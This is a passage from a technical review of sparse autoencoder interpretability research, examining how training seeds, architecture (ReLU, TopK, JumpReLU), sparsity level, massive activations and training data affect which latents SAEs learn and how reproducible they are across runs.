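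Reconstruction measures separate SAEs most reliably, but they aren't a good substitute for practical tests. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post by the researchers behind the study that sae-probes is based on, observes that newer designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity but don't seem to do better at sparse probing in difficult conditions. It adds that most practical tests in SAEBench show no consistent improvement from them either. The audit makes this second observation harder to interpret, because a noisy test would show no consistent improvement even if newer designs were better.

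The other SAEBench authors don't appear to have replied to the audit publicly. The PyPI page for *SAE Bench* still listed SCR and TPP in early May 2026, shortly before the audit came out, and had already added sae-probes. It advises anyone testing a new design to train SAEs at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines, to avoid mistaking sparsity effects or statistical noise for progress. Its evaluation advice doesn't mention training seeds.

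Testing several sparsity levels provides some of the protection against chance results that repeated seeds would. If two designs were equally good and every run had independent initial weights, one particular design would win at all six sparsity levels only once in 64 comparisons. A lead at all six levels is much better evidence than a lead at one. The protection is weaker if all the runs share a seed or if different designs lead at different sparsity levels. If the leader varies, only repeated seeds can show whether the best design depends on sparsity.

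## Retraining with a new seed

Chanin's audit measured how much a new training seed changes an SAE's scores. A new seed can also change which latents the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose isolated this effect by changing only the initial weights.

### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose first compared two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%, a figure they kept in the 2026 conference version. A blog post from EleutherAI, where both work, gives about 53% for a pair of TopK SAEs, so the TopK design alone doesn't determine the overlap.

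The matching method has little to do with this result, since nearest-neighbour pairing gives almost the same share.

One of the interpretable unshared latents in the first SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the latent fires. The latent's partner in the other SAE has a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the other SAE might have concluded that Pythia-160M has no feature for these abbreviated country names.

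Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, which gave them 36 pairs to compare. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly with more runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that doesn't, but nine runs are too few to tell where it levels off.

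The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, although a fair number of unshared latents also fired often. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern when they matched the latents of two TopK SAEs one-to-one. The average similarity between partners was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

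Latents with more similar directions also tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the latents in each matched pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

### Stable and unstable latents

To measure reproducibility latent by latent, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, a $k$ of 64 and a budget of 1 billion tokens, and again only the initial weights differed. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. With $d_i^{(0)}$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor and $d_j^{(s)}$ for that of latent $j$ in run $s$, the estimated probability that latent $i$ reappears is

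$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

A latent counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable.

The average of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs typically share about 75% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower share, 42%, on Pythia-160M, although both experiments used TopK SAEs and a threshold of 0.7. They also required the encoder directions to match, and they used twice as many latents, a different language model and MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

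Unstable latents contribute little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of latents, with four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Switching off the stable latents still damaged both reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. The four-to-one ratio more than offsets the difference in frequency, but stable latents also reach higher activations, which would explain some of their larger effect.

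Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Descriptions of stable latents more often concern phrases, grammar or topics, such as words related to peace. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

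Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents come from a real structure that SAEs divide up differently on each run, rather than from noise. For example, if several features have directions that all lie in one plane, two latents are enough to span the plane, and many different pairs span it equally well. Two SAEs could then cover the same plane without sharing any latents.

The team tested this explanation on synthetic activations in 32 dimensions with 100 true features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from several seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and matched the true features less well. The plane itself was still much more consistent across SAEs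 than chance would predict.

In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable latents do fill fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The team measured this by effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions occupies. From the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of the matrix of decoder directions, it is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_r q_r \log q_r\Big), \qquad q_r = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sum_t \sigma_t}$$

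In groups of equal size, this came to 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an effective rank of 65% means about 500 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 65% of the squared length of any direction. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of around 0.7, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. The region where unstable latents occur therefore recurs between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the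 plane-like mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable latents, but that they haven't shown it produces all of them.

Because stable latents recur, researchers can also collect them. The team pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and tuned the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had a higher automated interpretability score on SAEBench (0.850 against 0.818). Its scores for one-latent probing, SCR and TPP differed by less than 0.02, which is within the evaluation noise Chanin found for such scores. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained from random weights for equally long. Tuning made some of the pooled latents less reproducible again, so unstable directions probably help reconstruction a little.

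### Width, sparsity and training time

Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared a smaller fraction of their latents when the SAEs were wider or $k$ was higher, and a larger fraction when training was longer. They argue from these trends that feature absorption isn't the main reason runs disagree. Absorption becomes more common with sparser SAEs (lower $k$) and longer training, but both changes made runs agree more.

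The GPT-2 experiments support the trends for $k$ and training time. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. Runs became more similar as the training budget increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, though by less and less, while the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

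The effect of width is less consistent. This table gives the stable share of TopK SAEs at three widths:

| Language model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

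On Gemma-2-2B, wider SAEs are less stable, as Paulo and Belrose would predict, but at layer 4 of both smaller models they are more stable. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 47% of the latents in the widest SAEs are unstable, compared with 10% at half the width. This abrupt change might mean that many latents failed to train properly. Whatever the cause, a layer or width chosen for convenience doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much seeds matter in general.

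### The similarity of random dictionaries

An average similarity between two dictionaries is hard to judge without knowing what unrelated dictionaries would score. The answer isn't zero, because each latent is compared with thousands of others and the best match counts. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity that averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ such similarities is roughly

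$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.16, and a more exact calculation gives 0.14. The baseline rises considerably with fewer dimensions but only slowly with more latents.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derived such a baseline from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. It predicted the similarity of random dictionaries to within 0.03%. Liu applied it to SAEs trained on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, whose activations have 128 dimensions. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when SAEs from different seeds were still no more alike than random dictionaries. The similarity of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. The baseline was therefore about 0.30, so a raw similarity of 0.30 would mean no more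 agreement than chance.

On Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline. The baseline is much lower in 1,024 dimensions, so these multiples don't show that the SAEs are more reproducible than the small transformer's, which had a multiple of 2.44. The widths that Liu tested can't have exceeded about 10,000 latents, which puts the baseline at 0.12 or less and the raw similarity below about 0.57. The baseline also limits how high the multiple can go, because similarity can't exceed 1. With a baseline of 0.30, identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. A fairer scale would be $(s - b)/(1 - b)$, for a similarity $s$ and a baseline $b$, which puts random dictionaries at 0 and identical ones at 1. On this scale the order reverses, with the small transformer's SAEs scoring about 0.61 and those on Pythia-410M at most about 0.51.

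Raw similarity can also rise for reasons unrelated to learning. When Liu reset dead latents during training, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 after ten passes, which would have suggested excellent agreement if training had stopped there. It later dropped below that of SAEs trained without resetting.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* gives a similar warning about short training runs. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. (*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* has the same abstract, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.)

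The correction matters much less for the main results on Pythia-160M and GPT-2. In 768 dimensions, a random pair of directions has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.7, so counts of shared latents need no adjustment. An average similarity of 0.80 falls only to about 0.76 when rescaled. The baseline is more informative for low similarities. When Paulo and Belrose's encoder and decoder matchings paired a latent with different partners, the average similarity was 0.33, roughly twice what random dictionaries would give, so even those latents are not entirely unrelated.

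Random directions are also a lenient baseline. Two SAEs trained on the same activations will both point towards the directions in which those activations vary most, so they could beat the baseline without sharing any features. As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. Many latents still received high automated interpretability scores, so a high score does not guarantee that a latent will reappear.

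### Whether ReLU or TopK is more consistent

Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. They add that two earlier studies found over 90% of latents shared between ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, though those SAEs had fewer latents. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven designs and the basic ReLU design was less consistent. TopK had an MCC of about 0.80.

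The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs compared on | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 in the main runs | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion in the main runs | 500 million | 1 billion |
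| Sparsity | similar across designs | whichever setting was most consistent | several levels per design |
| Measure | share of latents matched at 0.7 or more | average similarity (MCC) | share of latents that nearly always reappear |
| Most consistent | ReLU and Gated | TopK and BatchTopK | ReLU |

The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues are the most detailed, because they report reconstruction alongside stability. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

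| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

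HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several sparsity levels. At an L0 of about 60, the stable share ranges from 52% to 81% across designs, a much wider range than changing $k$ produces, but TopK and BatchTopK are practically identical.

The team describes ReLU's stability as part of a trade-off, since ReLU reconstructs worse at the same L0. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain the stability, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 has more stable latents and far fewer unstable ones than the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, though the two reconstruct about equally well. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that both explain 0.902 of the variance differ in the same way. In these comparisons, however, the more stable SAE is less sparse. The ReLU SAE, for example, uses almost three times as many latents per input as the TopK SAE.

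The team's figures vary somewhat between experiments. Another of their tables lists a stable share of 45% for TopK SAEs at the same layer and width, compared with 52% here. That seven-point gap is still small next to the 29-point gap between TopK and ReLU.

Tuning is unlikely to explain why ReLU did badly in the other experiment. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest consistency, which should have helped ReLU as much as TopK unless the search missed the best penalties. Choosing settings this way could have left the designs at different sparsity levels, but ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 were far more stable than TopK SAEs at every level tested.

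Rarely active latents are a better explanation. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had many latents that seldom fired and matched poorly, which pulled the average down. A latent that almost never fires receives little training and stays close to its random starting direction, so its best match in another run will have a similarity of about 0.15. In the GPT-2 experiments, fewer than 1% of ReLU latents were unstable, so hardly any can have stayed that close to their starting directions. Those experiments also used an extra loss to revive dead latents and twice as much training data. If this explanation is right, the low consistency on Pythia-160M is due more to how the ReLU SAEs were trained than to the ReLU design.

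The papers' training methods differed in other ways, so "ReLU SAE" and "TopK SAE" don't mean quite the same designs in each. Song and colleagues say in their preprint that their ReLU SAEs didn't fix decoder directions at length one and instead multiplied each activation in the L1 penalty by the length of its decoder direction. They also trained TopK SAEs without the usual auxiliary loss.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that 70% of one SAE's latents match at a similarity of 0.95 and the rest at 0.15, while 60% of another's match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.65. The second SAE has the higher average similarity, 0.83 against 0.71, but the first shares more latents with a threshold of 0.7. The rankings differ because the matches at 0.65 raise the second SAE's average but fall below the threshold. The threshold's exact value seems less important, since Gerasimov and colleagues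 varied it and the designs kept the same order.

Song and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for expecting TopK to be consistent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Older methods of dictionary learning often have this property. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt concerns a dictionary $A$ and activation vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries. It requires that no two different vectors of this kind give the same reconstruction:

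$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

If two dictionaries of this kind perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data, with at most $k$ latents active per input, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents.

TopK guarantees that at most $k$ latents are active, which an L1 penalty does not, but real SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's other conditions. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, and the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left about 10% of the variance unexplained. It also guarantees its result only for a specially constructed data set of $k \binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of latents. With 16 latents and three active, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues tested this case on synthetic data with only 50,000 examples, and TopK still recovered the true features much better than ReLU did. The theorem's conditions are therefore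 sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem is little help in predicting how an SAE with 16,384 latents will behave. Song and colleagues treat agreement on real activations as an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

On GPT-2, the evidence that ReLU is more reproducible than TopK is fairly strong, because two teams found it independently and the gap was large. On Pythia-160M, the question is still open. One way to test it would be to apply both teams' measures to the same set of SAEs, leaving out latents that rarely fire. If TopK were still more reproducible, the language model or layer would be a more likely cause than the training recipe or the measure.

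### Changing the seed or the architecture

The figures above compare SAEs of the same design, so they can't show whether architecture changes the features an SAE learns. One design can be more reproducible than another and still learn the same features. To test for a difference, researchers have to match the latents of one design with those of another and compare that overlap with the overlap between two seeds of the same design.

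An informal experiment with 73 SAEs, most of them trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, does include both kinds of comparison. It changed the data set, seed, design, sparsity or width and counted how many latents had a close enough nearest neighbour by decoder direction. The data were either OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, or TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Except where width changed, these SAEs had 12,288 latents:

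| What changed | Latents matched, OpenWebText | Latents matched, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 55% | 56% |
| Design (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% | 43–45% |
| Sparsity ($k$ of 16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% | 33–50% |
| Width, narrower SAE's latents found in the wider | 73–89% | 77–80% |
| Width, wider SAE's latents found in the narrower | 26–47% | 22–43% |

Changing the data set had the largest effect. Only 6% of latents matched between TinyStories and RedPajama, a large mixture of web text and other sources, and just 29% matched between the two most similar data sets tested.

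The results for width depend on the direction of the comparison. Most of a narrow SAE's latents have a counterpart in a wider one, but the wider SAE has too many latents for the narrow one to match them all. When 12,288 latents are compared with 3,072, one-to-one matching could pair at most 25% of the larger set, so the observed 26% doesn't show that the wider SAE lacks the narrow one's features.

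On OpenWebText, switching from TopK to BatchTopK changed the latents about as much as switching seeds. The two architectures matched on 54% of latents, while two TopK SAEs with different seeds matched on 55%. Without the seed comparison, a researcher could easily have taken the 54% as proof that the two architectures learn different features.

On TinyStories, changing the design had a larger effect than changing the seed. The effect of design may be larger than the table suggests, because the SAEs of different designs appear to have started from the same seed, which can make them agree more. If so, even the OpenWebText result could hide a real difference between designs. But JumpReLU sets its sparsity through a penalty, so some of the difference attributed to design may come from unequal L0.

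These figures are too rough to settle the question. The experiment used only one pair of seeds, and two of the TinyStories percentages each appear twice, for different comparisons, which may be a copying error. It also left out plain ReLU, the design that differed most from TopK in stability. A fair test would train each design with several seeds at a matched L0 and measure the overlap between designs only for SAEs with different seeds. If that overlap were no lower than the overlap between seeds of the same design, the choice of architecture would have no detectable effect on which features an SAE learns.

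## Changing sparsity, preprocessing and training data

Even when researchers compare designs at the same L0, the value they choose affects which features an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE trained far from it learns the wrong latents. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free parameter, where a lower value makes each input easier to interpret but reconstruction somewhat worse.

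### Why a low L0 mixes features

Their smallest experiment uses synthetic activations in 20 dimensions, built from five perpendicular features. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the average input contains two features and the correct L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0 over a batch. The SAE moved away from that solution, and its latents for the four features other than $f_0$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$. When $f_0$ tended not to occur with the other features, these latents gained a negative component instead.

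An SAE with too few active latents has to leave out some features that are present. It can reduce the resulting error by building part of a missing feature into a latent that is active. Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1, and that 40% of inputs contain only $f_1$, 40% contain both and 20% contain neither. The SAE may use one latent per input. If that latent points along $f_1$, it misses $f_2$ whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the latent tilts towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$, the error becomes

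$$0.4\sin^2\theta + 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The average reconstruction error is lowest, at 0.15, when the latent is tilted by about 32 degrees. The tilted latent reconstructs better on average but no longer represents $f_1$ alone. Adding a second latent midway between the two features would eliminate the error, since the SAE could then use one latent for $f_1$ alone and the other for the combination.

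Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Their theorem covers SAEs without bias vectors and predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together. In their experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the trained SAEs have a decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing reduces the error only when features are correlated.

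A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a correct L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent, yet the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). At any L0 below 11, the sparsity-fidelity frontier would rank the true dictionary behind a mixed one. This weakens the evidence in the papers that introduced the newer designs, because those papers relied mainly on the frontier.

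At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many stayed correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think an SAE with too many active latents is under less pressure to move away from the correct features. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and ended at 11 kept many incorrect latents.

These results suggest another possible explanation for the earlier finding that a lower $k$ makes TopK latents on GPT-2 more stable across seeds. If the correct L0 for that layer is well above 32, SAEs trained at $k = 32$ could be more stable because they learn the same mixtures of features. Agreement between seeds alone therefore doesn't show that latents match the model's features.

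### Finding the right L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features a language model's activations contain on average, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. It is the average similarity between the decoder directions of a single SAE:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents. If the true features are roughly perpendicular, correct latents should be too. Latents that have absorbed the same extra feature point partly in the same direction. For example, if two latents each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. Unlike the mean correlation coefficient, this measure can be computed without a second SAE or a list of true features.

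On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ averaged over five seeds was lowest at the correct L0. For an SAE with only 25 latents, it was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the number of the 25 most frequent features present on an input, on average. The correct L0 therefore depends on width, so SAEs of different widths with the same L0 may not be equally well tuned.

The language model experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens with three seeds at each L0. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values. Its minimum was in the flat range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked instead for the bend where the sharp rise began, at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing performance over more than 100 tasks also peaked there. Llama-3.2-1B had a clearer minimum, and its bend and probing peak were again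 at about 200.

Probing depends only on when latents fire, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ depends only on decoder directions, so their agreement is better evidence than either would be alone. It still doesn't establish that 200 is the correct L0, because locating the bend in the curve is a judgement, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

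For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they put the best L0 at 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they surveyed across various models have an L0 below 100. Many comparisons between SAE designs also used L0 values below 100. If the argument is right, those comparisons ranked SAEs whose latents were mixing features.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at different sparsity levels

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, training each SAE on 1 billion tokens. At low L0, the two designs behaved similarly, with high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and poor probing scores. BatchTopK reached its lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ at an L0 of about 200, and JumpReLU at 250 to 300. At high L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and JumpReLU's probing scores were much better.

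This may be because JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately, which BatchTopK can't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents appeared cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, as if L0 were too low for some and too high for others. On the synthetic data, a wide range of JumpReLU penalties also produced an L0 close to the correct value.

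The designs differed in their training as well as their thresholds. The JumpReLU SAEs used a training method from Anthropic with its own sparsity penalty and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, while BatchTopK used $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The paper doesn't report how many seeds were used for this comparison, so the 50-to-100-point difference between the minima is less certain than the large gap at high L0.

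When the effect of design depends on L0, statisticians call this an interaction. These invented scores follow the same pattern:

| Design | L0 of 50 | L0 of 200 | L0 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 80 | 84 | 76 |
| JumpReLU | 80 | 84 | 82 |

Sparsity explains all of the variance in the first two columns, but in the last column alone, design explains all of it. Across the whole table, design accounts for 13% of the variance, sparsity for 61% and their interaction for 26%. So neither factor can be ranked above the other in general, and the size of JumpReLU's advantage depends on the L0. The 2019 disentanglement study counted any such interaction as part of the effect of regularisation strength, which makes tuning look more important relative to the choice of objective.

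### How massive activations distort training

Preprocessing can also change which latents look important. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations often concentrate 70% to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

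An SAE can represent PC1 with one latent, but TopK training does not favor this solution. Suppose the input is $a$ times a unit vector $v$. One latent along $v$ with activation $a$ reconstructs it perfectly. Two latents at 60 degrees on either side of $v$, each with activation $a$, also reconstruct it perfectly because their sideways parts cancel. The sideways direction can be any direction perpendicular to $v$, so another training run can learn a different pair. If the two runs' sideways directions are perpendicular, latents from different pairs have a similarity of only 0.25.

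These latents also look more important than they are, because switching off one of the pair leaves its partner's sideways part uncancelled. The squared error is then $a^2$, as large as if both were off, and three quarters of it lies in the sideways direction. In a similar test on four language models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the parts of important latents outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

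Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, with $k = 64$ and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they switched each one off, and counted a latent as shared if an SAE trained with another seed had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. But the latents that jointly reconstruct the first principal component made up only about 1% of live latents.

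Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. When an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the unexplained share outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, and this factor is about 890 for Qwen.

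To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component before training and add it back to the reconstruction, a method they call bypass. This frees latents for the rest of the activation. Without it, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions aligned with PC1 on tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On Qwen, bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%. On the other models, that error fell by less than 5%. Average sparse probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every model tested.

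Some researchers already avoid most of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalise each activation, and the developers of Qwen Scope, a public collection, removed the most extreme activations. The effect was also much smaller on Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 accounts for 78% of the variance and 87% of the 50 most important latents recurred even without bypass. The SAEBench audit relies mainly on that model, so its results are less likely to depend on this choice.

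### Bypass compared with a change of objective

Delisle and Tan trained TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs with and without bypass, using five seeds for each. Averaging their results over eight language models gives these changes in the percentage of latents shared between seeds:

| Change | 50 most important latents | All live latents |
|---|---|---|
| Add bypass to TopK | +55 points | +1 point |
| Switch from TopK to BatchTopK | +6 points | +1 point |
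| Switch from TopK to ReLU with an L1 penalty | +64 points | +21 points |
| Switch from TopK to ReLU, both with bypass | +9 points | +22 points |

For the most important latents, bypass matters far more than the choice between TopK and BatchTopK, but slightly less than switching to ReLU. On GPT-2, the percentage of these latents that were shared rose from 6% to 79% with bypass and to 99% with ReLU. For the dictionary as a whole, only switching to ReLU makes a substantial difference. Bypass also reduces ReLU's advantage on the most important latents from 64 points to 9, but leaves its advantage across the dictionary unchanged.

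The L1 penalty probably explains most of ReLU's advantage in reproducibility. In the 60-degree example, the pair of latents has a total activation of $2a$ and the single latent only $a$, so an L1 penalty favours the single latent. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. With the stronger penalty, the shared percentage of the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction hardly changed. On Pythia-1.4B, a still stronger penalty raised sharing across the dictionary from 62% to 79%, close to ReLU's 84%, and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

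These results also help explain the disagreement over Pythia-160M, where Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Delisle and Tan found the reverse on the same model: 77% of live ReLU latents were shared, compared with 49% of TopK latents, at similar sparsity. They excluded latents that fired on fewer than about one token in a thousand. Their SAEs also had fewer latents and were trained on a different layer, so the comparison isn't exact. But the comparison supports the explanation that rarely active latents lowered ReLU's average in the earlier experiment, and it makes the language model itself a less likely cause.

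Small changes in tuning can matter as much as a change of design. When Delisle and Tan raised the sparsity penalty of Gated SAEs on Pythia-6.9B from 7 to 8, the percentage of the top 50 that was shared rose from 15% to 77%, while L0 fell from about 70 to 58. Comparing Gated with another design could therefore lead to opposite conclusions at these two settings.

Much of the apparent instability of important latents on GPT-2 depends on which tokens researchers use to rank them. Leaving the first token of each text out of the importance calculation raised the shared percentage for ordinary TopK SAEs from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining.

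### Training with less data

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data for four SAE designs: ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They used L0 settings of 80 and 160 for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and six penalty strengths for ReLU.

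As with BatchTopK, reconstruction approached the 500-million-token level early for ReLU. Most other SAEBench scores rose and fell without a consistent trend. For two ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

| Training tokens | Probing, $\lambda = 0.012$ | Probing, $\lambda = 0.015$ | Interpretability, $\lambda = 0.012$ | Interpretability, $\lambda = 0.015$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
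| 5 million | 0.756 | 0.791 | 0.703 | 0.696 |
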